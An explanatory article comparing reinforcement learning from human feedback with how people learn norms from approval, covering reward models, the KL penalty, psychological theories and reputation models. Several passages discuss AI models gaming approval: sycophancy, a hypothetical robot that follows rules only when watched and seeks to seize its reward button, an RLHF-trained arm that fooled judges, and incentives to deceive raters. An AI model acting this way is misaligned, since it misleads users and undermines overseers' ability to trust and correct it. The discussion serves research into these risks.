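# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Compared with Learning Norms from Social Approval

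## How raters train a model and how people learn norms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would choose. Developers then train the chatbot on those predictions. RLHF became widely known when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and leading developers have used it extensively since.

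People also learn from others' approval and disapproval. A child who grabs a toy gets a sharp look, and a new employee who talks over a colleague notices the silence afterwards. Each may learn a social norm, a rule that nobody stated. Someone who has internalized a norm follows it even when unobserved, but someone who only wants to please may not. What to expect of a model trained on approval therefore depends partly on how closely its training resembles the way people learn norms.

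### The training procedure

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of RLHF that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, into an assistant called InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a pretrained model, a network that had learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Such a network continues the text it is given, so it doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book*, a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France responds with a question about the capital of Germany.

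OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also worked as raters, the people who compare or score a model's outputs for use in training. For each prompt, they ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. These choices are relative, so the winning answer may be wrong if the alternative was worse, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*.

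The choices then trained a reward model, a network that predicts raters' judgments and later scores outputs in their place. It is a language model with its word-predicting output layer removed, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score *r*. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model ties scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

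Suppose answer A scores 2.5 and answer B scores 1.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. The scores therefore rank answers without marking any as acceptable or forbidden.

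Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all recorded pairs. In the example, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. The unexpected choice, B, also pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as hard, in the opposite direction. The formula does not distinguish between 73 raters in 100 liking A and every rater leaning slightly towards it. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of raters from their own training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of other raters 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

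In the last step the language model becomes the policy: the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

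where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π the policy and π_ref the model it started as. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from that starting model, and β sets its weight.

A weak penalty can turn raters' moderate preference for an answer into near certainty that the policy will give it. Suppose A and B, whose scores differ by 1, are the only possible answers and are equally likely at the start. The policy that maximizes the objective gives A with probability σ(1/β), where β is the penalty's weight. With β = 1, that is 73%, the same as A's predicted share of raters' choices. With β = 0.1, it is 99.995%.

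OpenAI's team added the penalty to limit overoptimization, which means pushing a learned score so high that the quality it was meant to measure stops rising or falls. They also mixed in more training on ordinary text, because the reinforcement learning had worsened results on several standard language tests. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-size GPT-3.

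### What stays fixed, and when

While the policy trains, the reward model and the starting model do not change, and no person judges the outputs. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage, so the approval that shaped InstructGPT was predicted from raters' earlier choices. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard this as a practical strength because the learner does not have to wait for a human, and the human does not have to be there all the time.

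Developers can replace the reward model between training runs. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which raters compare outputs of the current best policy, and developers use those comparisons to train a new reward model and then a new policy against it. In their project, most comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models. Later developers repeated the cycle more times. According to the RLHF Book, Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2, and by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many.

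In some designs, the judge also changes during training. In their 2017 Atari experiments, the usual starting point for modern RLHF, Christiano and colleagues kept updating the reward predictor while the game-playing agent learned. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) covers recent systems that revise their scoring criteria as the policy improves. The reward model is therefore fixed within one run of the standard procedure, but it changes over a year of a laboratory's work.

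A thumbs-down from a user of the finished chatbot does not change the model that wrote the response, though the developer may use it to train a later model.

### Training in 2025 and 2026

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and programming, developers often base the reward on a program's check of the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that such rewards are reliable but need a checkable outcome, while reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but are opaque and need people or other judges to supply the preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even when a program can check mathematics or code, somebody must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

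Developers therefore combine these methods. In 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published an unusually clear description of how it trained its reasoning model R1. According to the RLHF Book, DeepSeek first trained the model to imitate more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples from an earlier model, R1-Zero. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers, followed by a second round of imitation on about 800,000 filtered examples. A last stage of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests, and preference reward models scored the responses to the general requests.

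A language model can judge answers against written principles and produce the preferences that raters would otherwise have given. In this field, a list of principles that applies to every prompt is called a constitution, and a list for one prompt or one kind of task is called a rubric. In Shan and Shao's notation, the reward from a rubric is a weighted sum, Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the judge's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. A rubric for a question about a medicine might give 0.5 to accuracy, 0.3 to saying when to see a doctor and 0.2 to plain wording, so an accurate, plainly worded answer that doesn't say when to see a doctor earns 0.7. The policy then usually trains on the same objective as before, including the KL penalty.

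Developers still use human choices to train models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and mentions workers from data platforms who help through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data for reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, reports that AI-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as examples to imitate, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The proportions of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models are not public.

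This limits what a comparison with social approval can cover. The result from a program that checks a proof isn't anyone's approval, and a model trained against a constitution is somewhat like a person with a rulebook. The analogy fits best where a reward model stands in for human raters, which explains an unknown fraction of a current chatbot's behavior.

### Norms, sanctions and internalization

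A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group upholds by approving of those who follow it or disapproving of those who break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives as examples the rule against breaking promises and the unwritten rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Disapproval separates a norm from a habit. If most people in an office eat at noon and nobody minds when a colleague eats at one, eating at noon is only a habit.

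Philosophers disagree about whether a norm must exist as a rule in people's heads. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed an innate mechanism that infers a rule from behaviour, stores it, and motivates people to obey it and to punish those who break it. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews instead define norms as patterns of conformity that social pressure or sanctions help to maintain, whatever mix of mental processes underlies them. Under their definition, a language model could count as taking part in a norm based on its behaviour and how others respond to it. Sripada and Stich's account would require evidence about what happens inside the model. It would also require some drive to enforce the rule on others, which nothing in the RLHF objective trains for.

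A sanction is any act that conveys social approval or disapproval. People can show disapproval through frowns, correction, open criticism, fines, exclusion from the group or physical violence. Gossip is also a sanction, though the offender may never hear it and may learn of it only when others stop inviting them.

Internalization means coming to follow a norm for its own sake, so that the behaviour persists when nobody rewards or watches it. Instrumental conformity, by contrast, stops once the reward, punishment or audience is gone. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. A diner who feels they should tip 20% may still leave without doing so, so one lapse does not prove that the diner hasn't internalized the norm. A single act of compliance does not prove internalization either. Westra and Andrews cite four motives that can all lead to the same conforming act: copying people who seem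 to know better, seeking praise or avoiding blame, feeling bound by others' expectations, and acting on one's own convictions.

The usual test of whether a norm has been internalised is whether the behaviour persists without reward. Persistence is weaker evidence in a language model than in a person, because reward ends for every model when training ends, and the trained behaviour continues simply because the network's parameters stay the same. A more informative test would vary whether the model's situation looks like one in which somebody is scoring its behaviour.

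People acquire norms by at least three routes:

- **Reward and punishment.** Someone gives evaluative feedback, meaning reward or punishment intended to change what the learner does later. Theories differ on whether such feedback works as a pleasure or pain in its own right or as information about what the other person wants.
- **Watching.** Children pick up norms without any deliberate teaching, sometimes after seeing an action once. They readily take what is common for what is correct, and they will copy even the pointless steps in a demonstration and criticize playmates who leave them out.
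- **Being told.** A parent states the rule or a mentor explains it, and the learner may adopt it by a deliberate decision.

In everyday life, people learn norms through a mix of approval, instruction and example. A scolding usually comes with an explanation, and a child who sees a classmate scolded learns about punishment by watching. To show that approval taught a norm, one has to rule out instruction and example, and the same is true for chatbots. Pretraining exposes a model to a huge record of human behavior, the contractors' sample answers give it demonstrations to copy, and a constitution gives it explicit rules. A finished model's courtesy may therefore come mostly from these sources rather than from raters' approval.

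### The comparison and four differences

The strongest case for the comparison is that both processes use other people's approval to shape a learner who was never given a full list of rules. RLHF exists because designers could not write down a formula for a good answer, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, and had to ask people to recognize one instead. Parents teaching tact are in much the same position. Both kinds of learner must generalize from verdicts on particular acts to a standard that covers new ones. InstructGPT did this to some extent. It sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data, and raters who had not contributed to its training preferred its answers about as often as raters who had.

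Shared vocabulary is weaker support for the comparison. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" in machine learning to operant conditioning, the study of how consequences change an animal's behaviour. The fact that engineers took the idea from that field does not show that children learn manners that way.

Four differences might undo the comparison, or might turn out not to matter much.

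1. Raters are anonymous. The policy receives a number that pools the choices of many people, and nothing in it identifies who approved or why. A child knows whether the frown came from a grandmother or from a rival. If people learn equally well from strangers whom they cannot identify, this difference is superficial.

2. The reward model is fixed during training. It applies the same standard to the policy's last answer as to its first, however much the policy has changed in between. Human approvers get bored, raise their expectations and change their minds. Lambert and colleagues note that reinforcement learning inherited an assumption of stable rewards, although human preferences drift.

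3. No relationship or reputation carries over between ratings. In the standard procedure one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, and the score for one answer does not depend on how the policy treated anybody before. (A prompt can contain the earlier turns of a conversation, but the next prompt starts afresh.) People meet again. They also have reputations: what others believe about them from their past conduct, which affects how others treat them later.

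4. Optimization can exploit approvers in ways that peers might notice. A policy trains on a very large number of scored attempts, and any error the reward model makes in an answer's favour is a way to score higher. One such route is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A friend who hears the same compliment every day may start to discount it, whereas a fixed reward model will pay for it every time. Whether friends in fact notice, and how soon, is something that experiments can measure.

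## Theories of how approval teaches a norm

A person who stops interrupting after colleagues frown may have learned that interrupting is rude, or only that it brings frowns. Someone who learned only that it brings frowns may start interrupting again when those colleagues are gone. Researchers disagree about which lesson approval normally teaches, and how closely RLHF resembles moral education depends on who is right.

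Theories of how approval teaches a norm address different parts of the process. Some concern what a frown or a score conveys to the learner. Others concern what the learner does with that signal, or who gives it, which may be a devoted parent or a paid stranger. RLHF differs from family life in all three respects, so an argument that settles one question can leave the others open.

### Approval as ordinary reinforcement

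On the simplest view, praise works on a person the way food works on a hungry rat. Behaviour that brings praise becomes more frequent, and behaviour that brings a scolding becomes rarer. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* defends this as an account of how norms began to spread among early humans. Its main argument is that approval and disapproval teach more safely and quickly than physical consequences do. Eating a poisonous mushroom can be fatal, and a farmer whose crop fails the next year cannot tell whether to blame the technique, the seed, the soil or the weather. A scolding is less harmful, and a knowledgeable neighbour can object to a bad technique while the farmer is still using it.

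The argument depends on learners being able to trust their approvers, since a neighbour might want the farmer to fail. According to the paper, life in small cooperative groups kept people's interests roughly aligned. In a collective hunt, for example, every participant can see who takes too much meat and has an interest in stopping them. In RLHF, by contrast, the policy cannot learn to discount a careless rater, because the algorithm makes a high-scoring answer more probable regardless of whose ratings produced the score. The developer therefore has to choose the raters and check their work.

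The account fits RLHF easily, partly because it defines a norm minimally, as a regularity in behaviour. By that standard, both a chatbot that reliably declines to insult people and a dog that sits for praise have acquired a norm. The paper leaves internalization as a further question.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) argues against Sripada and Stich's proposal of an innate norm mechanism and offers a more detailed mechanism, with more evidence. In several experiments, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. A more recent study found that people use the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms to learn which option a group prefers and to learn which of two boxes earns points.

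A defender of the innate mechanism can object that these are matters of taste, where a view may be common in the group but nobody is obliged to share it. Heyes replies that people hardly distinguish what is common from what is obligatory. Children between 4 and 13 who hear that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who listens to another, and say things like "that's not allowed". This reply has some force, but shared brain circuitry shows only that approval acts as a reward, and approval may have other effects too.

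Heyes argues that ordinary reinforcement can produce something close to internalization. Victorian children may have learned to stand whenever an adult entered the room because standing brought smiles and attention. After enough repetitions, standing could become a reflex, or the bodily feeling of getting up could become rewarding in itself because it had so often coincided with smiles. In the second case, called conditioned reinforcement, the child enjoys standing and no longer expects anything for it. If this is right, a learner trained with rewards can come to want something other than rewards.

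But in this example the cue for standing is an adult's arrival, so an adult is always in the room. We therefore can't learn from it what a child does alone, which is when internalization matters most.

Heyes thinks that behaviour depends on explicit rules as well as reinforcement, and that the rules have a growing influence from middle childhood. Children learn both the rules and the practice of thinking in rules from what other people say about right and wrong. They also learn guilt and indignation from others. Heyes presents this account as a framework that still needs testing.

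Some of Heyes's claims about the learner are easy to check. A Victorian child with the habit of standing would have found it hard to stop even when told to. Researchers could run an equivalent test on a language model by heavily rewarding a mannerism, such as complimenting the user's question, then telling the model to stop and counting how often it still does so. They would also have to give the model the same instruction before the reward training, because the mannerism might come from imitating polite people.

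Rats and chimpanzees learn readily from rewards, yet researchers have found little evidence that animals reward or punish one another in order to teach. If approval needs only ordinary reinforcement, we would expect such teaching to be more common. The explanation may have more to do with approvers than with learners, since an animal could be able to learn from approval but never meet another animal that offers it.

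### Approval as a message

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) raises the puzzle about animals but draws a different conclusion from it. It argues that approval works best when the learner takes it as a comment on what they are doing, and that most animals cannot interpret such comments.

Their argument depends on a distinction from reinforcement-learning theory. Reward is how good or bad an experience is. Value is the learner's estimate of the future reward that an action or situation leads to. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain result, the value of a situation *s* is

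$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

where *a* is an action, *r* its immediate reward, *s′* the situation that follows, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose that eating honey is worth 10, nothing else is worth anything, and γ is 0.9. An open jar has a value of 10. A closed jar has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because opening it pays nothing but leads to the honey. Values therefore have to fit together, whereas rewards do not. Someone who is lactose intolerant may love the taste of ice cream and then feel sick, which is unlucky but not inconsistent.

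Because values are related, a comment on one action also gives information about others. Ho and colleagues imagine a mother who scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny butcher's knife. If he takes the scolding as a statement about value, he can infer that the counter and the shiny object are bad too, though nobody has scolded him for touching them. He should not infer that the refrigerator is bad, but a toddler who merely associates the scolding with whatever was nearby might start avoiding it as well. An experimenter could test this with harmless objects.

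The main example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. Her behavior once he is gone depends on how she interpreted his approval.

| How the daughter takes her father's praise | Why she shares while he is there | What she does after he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward to earn ("reward feedback") | Sharing brings praise | Sharing no longer pays, and she gradually gives it up |
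| As information about value ("value feedback") | She supposes that sharing leads to something good, such as lasting friendships | She continues, because silence is no evidence against sharing, but may stop if the benefits never appear |
| As a guide to what is worth wanting ("reward update") | She has come to enjoy sharing in itself | She continues, and may look for new ways to share |

Only reward update is full internalization. Value feedback gives the daughter her own reason to continue, but that reason is still instrumental.

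Ho and colleagues argue that reward feedback is a poor way to teach. Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to walk to a button and gives it one pellet for each step closer. A pigeon that maximizes pellets can step back and forth for as long as the pellets last. To close this loophole, the trainer has to take away a pellet for each backward step, and a complicated task has too many loopholes to close. When some of the same researchers asked people to train a virtual dog, people left such loopholes open and kept rewarding the dog for repeating progress it had just undone. People also tend to stop praising a learner who has mastered a task, which a learner who works for praise would experience as a loss of reward.

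This is mostly an argument about how people ought to learn, given how others teach. Ho and colleagues themselves call the evidence that people have the necessary abilities circumstantial, because much of it comes from studies of imitation. For example, infants who saw an adult turn on a light with her head copied this odd method only if her hands were free. That suggests infants look for the reasons behind what adults do, but it is weak evidence about praise. Although children keep up some praised behaviour for weeks after the praise stops, conditioned reinforcement should also produce some persistence. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show whether this account or Heyes's is right.

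RLHF divides the task of learning from approval between two networks. The reward model generalizes from raters' choices, which is a rudimentary way of working out what an approver wants. The policy is trained to earn high scores from the reward model. It cannot step back and forth to collect the same reward repeatedly, because each answer is a complete episode, but it can exploit the reward model's errors. The policy on its own therefore looks like a learner earning rewards, while the whole system looks somewhat like a learner interpreting approval as a message about what the approver wants.

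RLHF lacks much of the information the daughter can use. She knows that the praise comes from her father, what he tends to care about, and whether he praises everything. She can also tell a deliberate comment from an involuntary reaction. (Ho and colleagues give the example of children who can't help laughing when a classmate passes gas, but aren't recommending it.) The anonymity of raters is a serious loss if approval works as a message, but hardly matters if it works as ordinary reinforcement. The father can also say nothing and leave his daughter's opinion of sharing unchanged, whereas every answer the policy writes in training gets a score.

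Asking what remains when the father leaves is an awkward test for a language model, because its parameters stop changing when training ends. A behaviour can fade for lack of reward only if the learner is still learning. Even a daughter who cared only about praise would keep sharing if she lost the ability to learn on the day her father left. So a deployed model's steady good manners are compatible with every row of the table. Researchers could resume its training on tasks where good manners earn no reward and see whether the manners fade. But further training can overwrite many kinds of earlier behaviour, so fading would prove little by itself.

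### Approval in the imagination

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that imagined approval is central to human morality. A daughter, for example, can imagine her father's approval when he is out of the room. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects powerful future AIs to be ruthless by default, and he wanted to explain why people mostly are not.

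Byrnes proposes that approval teaches norms through a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. It responds most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. A person feels good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems displeased. The response then spreads to similar situations, including imagining what an absent person would think, so people come to take pride in following a rule even when nobody is watching. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone saving up for a car puts up with hardship now for a reward in three months, but is also already proud of the plan and probably telling friends about it.

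On this account, the daughter keeps getting rewards after her father leaves because she can still picture his face. The rewards also depend on whose face she pictures. People care most about impressing friends and idols, so their standards can shift when they come to admire somebody new. The standards in a reward model that stays fixed throughout a training run do not shift in this way.

The unusual feature of Approval Reward is that it responds to thoughts. Reinforcement-learning agents almost always have what Byrnes calls a "behaviorist" reward, which depends on what the agent does and not on what it is thinking. Suppose that somebody secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a deceptive streak. After all, keeping a rule out of sight earns it nothing, and breaking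 one out of sight costs it nothing. (The button has to be hidden because a robot that could see it would come to want the button pressed, and would eventually try to get hold of it.)

This comes close to contradicting Heyes's view that a child who gets smiles for standing can come to enjoy standing. The disagreement may arise partly because the circumstances differ. A robot that keeps learning and can tell when somebody is watching will learn that obeying unwatched earns no reward. Heyes's child can't learn this because an adult is always present. An experiment with artificial agents could vary this condition by rewarding some agents only when an observer is visible and others whether or not one is visible, then removing the observer.

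A standard reward model is behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, since it scores the text of an answer and has no access to the policy's internal activity. But RLHF differs from the secret button case because every answer the policy writes in training gets a score. Training therefore rewards the policy equally for learning to follow the raters' rules and for learning to be seen following them. The two lessons could lead to different behavior after training if the model can tell which conversations will be scored.

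Byrnes does not conclude that today's chatbots resemble the robot, because language models learn largely by imitating people. People have Approval Reward, so the models show some of the behaviour that goes with it. A model might write as though it took pride in its honesty, even if nothing inside it rewards imagined approval. Some alignment researchers consider such behaviour fake, brittle or unstable, and expect it to break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side in that debate.

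If the point about imitation is right, raters' approval may add little to the most human part of a chatbot's conduct, or may even weaken it. Researchers could test this by giving a model tasks where decency goes unrewarded, such as admitting a mistake nobody has noticed, and comparing its behavior before and after reward training.

The theory about people is speculative too. Byrnes attributes the mechanism to groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but their role is still a hypothesis. In this essay, he supports the theory mainly by showing how much of everyday life it would explain. Approval Reward is also not purely beneficial, since it leads people to seek credit and status and to avoid blame.

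One commenter worried that an AI with Approval Reward would cheat. People cannot edit their own minds and find it hard to fool others for long, but an AI might be able to do both. The commenter cited a robot arm trained with RLHF that had fooled its human judges. Byrnes shares the concern but has no proof that the idea must fail.

Another reader reported gaming the mechanism by replacing the vague person whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional character they chose. They began to feel pride in selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. This is a single self-report, but it illustrates a difference from RLHF, since people can partly choose whose approval they imagine, while a policy cannot choose who trains its reward model. A third commenter questioned the whole approach and thought the history of engineering complex systems was a better guide to AI than analogies with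 people.

### Norms as a community's pattern of sanctions

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts with the group rather than a pair such as a father and daughter or a robot and its owner. It defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, such as saying "hello" when they pick up the phone. Sanctions, meaning approval and disapproval, can also follow conventions. When a conventional pattern of sanctions is common across much of a society, the behaviour it encourages is a norm. One person therefore cannot create or change a norm alone.

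Gossip matters in this theory because of what it teaches the people who hear it. Someone who tells friends that the president has behaved appallingly is teaching those friends what people expect of presidents. All the theory requires of the friends is that they be sensitive to sanctions. In simplified form, the condition is

$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m)$$

where *a* is an act, *o* the situation, *m* the learner's memory, and *m′* the same memory altered so that somebody's disapproval follows an earlier instance of the act. Imagine remembering a colleague's joke at a funeral, and then imagine the same memory with the detail that the widow turned away. If the added detail makes you less likely to joke at funerals, you are sensitive to that sanction.

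No reward appears in the formula. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives matter and that their concepts could be restated in terms of reward, but they consider their version simpler because nobody has to specify a reward function. Even what counts as disapproval is a matter of convention. They retell how the anthropologist Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, kept missing their warnings about displays of emotion, so the hosts had to use stronger and stronger ones.

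The theory models human decisions on how a language model continues text. If it is right, a language model could pick up norms in pretraining from many accounts of people praising and blaming one another, much as people pick them up from gossip. Researchers could also turn the formula directly into a test by giving a model a short story with and without a line in which bystanders disapprove of an act, and measuring whether the line makes the model less likely to choose that act. A drop would show sensitivity to sanctions as Leibo and colleagues define it, but not that the model had internalized the norm, because anything good at predicting stories would behave the same way.

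Some of the evidence for the theory fits its rivals equally well. All three theories can accommodate the fact that many people come to love chili peppers, even though the peppers cause pain. Leibo and colleagues use this fact to illustrate how easily social influence overrides individual taste. Ho and colleagues cite it as evidence that people adopt the rewards of those around them, and add that it is extremely difficult to train rats to like chili. The difficulty with rats is a problem for the view that general learning fully explains the human preference, but Heyes allows that evolution made people more sensitive to social rewards than other primates are.

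In a study of Turkana herders in Kenya, described by Leibo and colleagues, researchers told participants about a warrior who had failed to contribute to a raid. Participants supported sanctions such as criticism, or refusing to lend him an animal, more often when he was a coward than when he was merely unskilled. Their disapproval thus distinguished misconduct from incompetence. A reward model returns a single number, so no one can tell from a low score whether the answer was dishonest or just mistaken.

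Leibo and colleagues also distinguish dealings between strangers, which norms govern, from dealings between friends and relatives, which depend on a shared history. Among friends, for example, whose turn it is to buy the drinks depends on who bought the last round, and an insult may be a running joke. The differences between RLHF and social life therefore matter more for some models than for others. A model that answers customers' questions deals with strangers, so it may lose little by learning from anonymous raters. A companion chatbot that remembers users' birthdays may lose more, because its raters' judgments don't reflect its history with a particular user.

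Leibo and colleagues' view of the raters is less favourable to the comparison. They suggest that raters may be less like voters than like a jury, although people often assume that RLHF measures what raters like. The company that owns the model decides what is appropriate and writes instructions, which the raters apply whatever their own preferences. A rater who enjoys blunt answers may have to mark one down for rudeness. The reward model would then learn something closer to the company's rules than to a community's opinion.

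If raters are like jurors, their anonymity is not a defect, because a verdict should not depend on who sits on the jury. But this argument is about what companies can ask of raters, and how far raters comply is an empirical question. Raters who applied clear rules mechanically would nearly always agree, except on close calls, but Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed only about 73% of the time. Personal taste, vague instructions or answers of nearly equal quality may explain the disagreement. Unlike jurors, who hear arguments from both sides and deliberate together, a rater normally just reads the answers and chooses.

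Leibo and colleagues would like models to learn more directly from communities. A group of comedy writers, for example, could fine-tune its own model on its own material and then let it keep learning from members' reactions, including implicit feedback and signs of emotion. Approval would again come from people with an identity and with standards that change with the group, but the incentive to exploit them would remain. A model that learns continually from people's reactions has more opportunities to discover what flatters them, and Leibo and colleagues warn that companies have a commercial reason to let companion chatbots mirror a user's biases. A community's approval also doesn't guarantee decency, because sanctions can stabilize harmful behaviour as well as cooperation.

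### What a trained model could have learned

The training objective can't be used to determine which theory fits a given model, because it depends only on the probabilities that the policy gives to answers. Two policies could respond identically to every training prompt even if one continues the text as a considerate person would and the other has something like the robot's interest in being noticed. They would receive the same scores and the same KL penalty. One may be easier for a network to learn, and training might favour it for that reason, but none of the theories predicts which one.

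Behavioural tests can still narrow the possibilities. If a model follows rules less often when the prompt makes clear that nobody will score the conversation, its behaviour is consistent with that of Byrnes's robot. If it follows them just as often, it may have formed a habit or internalized the rules, or it may not have treated the prompt as true.

Researchers could test the idea that approval is a message by varying who gives it. A model that interprets approval should adjust its behaviour more after praise from an expert than after the same praise from someone who likes everything. But a model that had merely read many stories in which people react that way would do the same. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow one behaviour from the pretrained network to the finished chatbot, and examine changes inside the network as well as in its answers.

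## Formal models of reputation and of optimizing for approval

Whichever theory of approval is right, a learner that can win approval by misleading someone has an incentive to do so, and simple mathematical models give a rough idea of how strong that incentive is. It depends heavily on whether the learner will meet the same approver again, which economists have modelled for decades. It also depends heavily on how hard the learner searches for ways to please, which AI researchers have studied because training involves a very intensive search.

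### Honesty in a lasting relationship

A builder could make a one-off gain, *g*, by billing a regular customer for an unnecessary repair. With probability *p*, the customer notices and never hires the builder again. Each later job would have been worth *b*, discounted relative to the job before it by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, which covers both the builder's impatience and the chance that the customer would have moved away anyway. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) introduces the economics of reputation through simplified models, and this one is very simple.

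The later jobs are worth δb + δ²b + … = δb/(1−δ) in total, so honesty pays when

$$g \le \frac{p\,\delta\,b}{1-\delta}$$

If g = 2, b = 1, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the later jobs are worth 9, and a 30% chance of losing them means an average loss of 2.7. This is more than the 2 gained by cheating, so the builder does better to be honest. The same condition applies to a builder who could cheat on every job. Counting today's job, always being honest with this customer is worth 10, while always cheating is worth about 8.1 because the customer eventually notices.

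The expected loss only narrowly exceeds the gain from cheating. If the customer notices only 20% of the time, the loss falls to 1.8 and cheating becomes profitable. The formula holds *p*, the chance of being noticed, fixed, but a builder can lower it by writing vaguer invoices, so a lasting relationship rewards concealment as well as honesty. Gossip counteracts concealment by increasing what the builder loses if the customer notices. If the customer would warn two neighbours who each offer as much work, the expected loss triples from 2.7 to 8.1.

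The model also assumes that the customer really would leave and that the builder could not easily find a replacement. For a builder with a long waiting list, *b* is close to zero, and the relationship gives hardly any protection.

With δ = 0 there are no later jobs, so the right-hand side is zero and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. But a builder who has internalized honesty would still be honest. The condition shows when a learner has a selfish reason to be honest, and when it isn't met, others have to rely on something else.

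### Why separately scored answers resemble a single meeting

Many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, so an honest answer earns the policy nothing on later prompts. That is the δ = 0 case. (Reinforcement learning has a discount factor of its own, and RLHF implementations usually set it to 1. That factor applies to the successive words of one answer, so it doesn't link one answer to the next.)

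Deception is still risky in RLHF, because a rater who sees through a misleading answer can mark it down immediately. Suppose an undetected deception scores 2 points more than honesty, a detected one scores *c* points less, and raters detect 30% of deceptions. Honesty then scores at least as well on average if 0.3*c* is at least 0.7 × 2, so *c* must be about 4.7 or more. The builder's customer may later learn the truth from another tradesman, but RLHF has no penalty for deceptions that come to light later, because the rater has usually moved on to other answers by then.

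Training on whole conversations narrows the gap between RLHF and formal models of reputation. Lambert's textbook notes that developers can model several turns as one longer episode. In such an episode, a user can discover a lie told in the second turn and react to it in the fifth. The discount factor δ is still zero between conversations, so training gives no weight to how a response affects later conversations.

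Raters can also learn between rounds of what *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls iterated RLHF, in which developers retrain the reward model on the latest policy's outputs. Raters who discover that confident answers often contain invented references can start marking them down, and later versions of the policy will earn less reward for them. But this later penalty gave the earlier version no incentive to avoid such answers, because its objective did not include its successors' scores. Relabelling corrects only the tricks that raters eventually recognize, whereas the builder's fear of losing a customer discourages even tricks that the customer has never seen.

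### How training multiplies a rare answer

While the reward model stays fixed, the RLHF objective has an exact solution. An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

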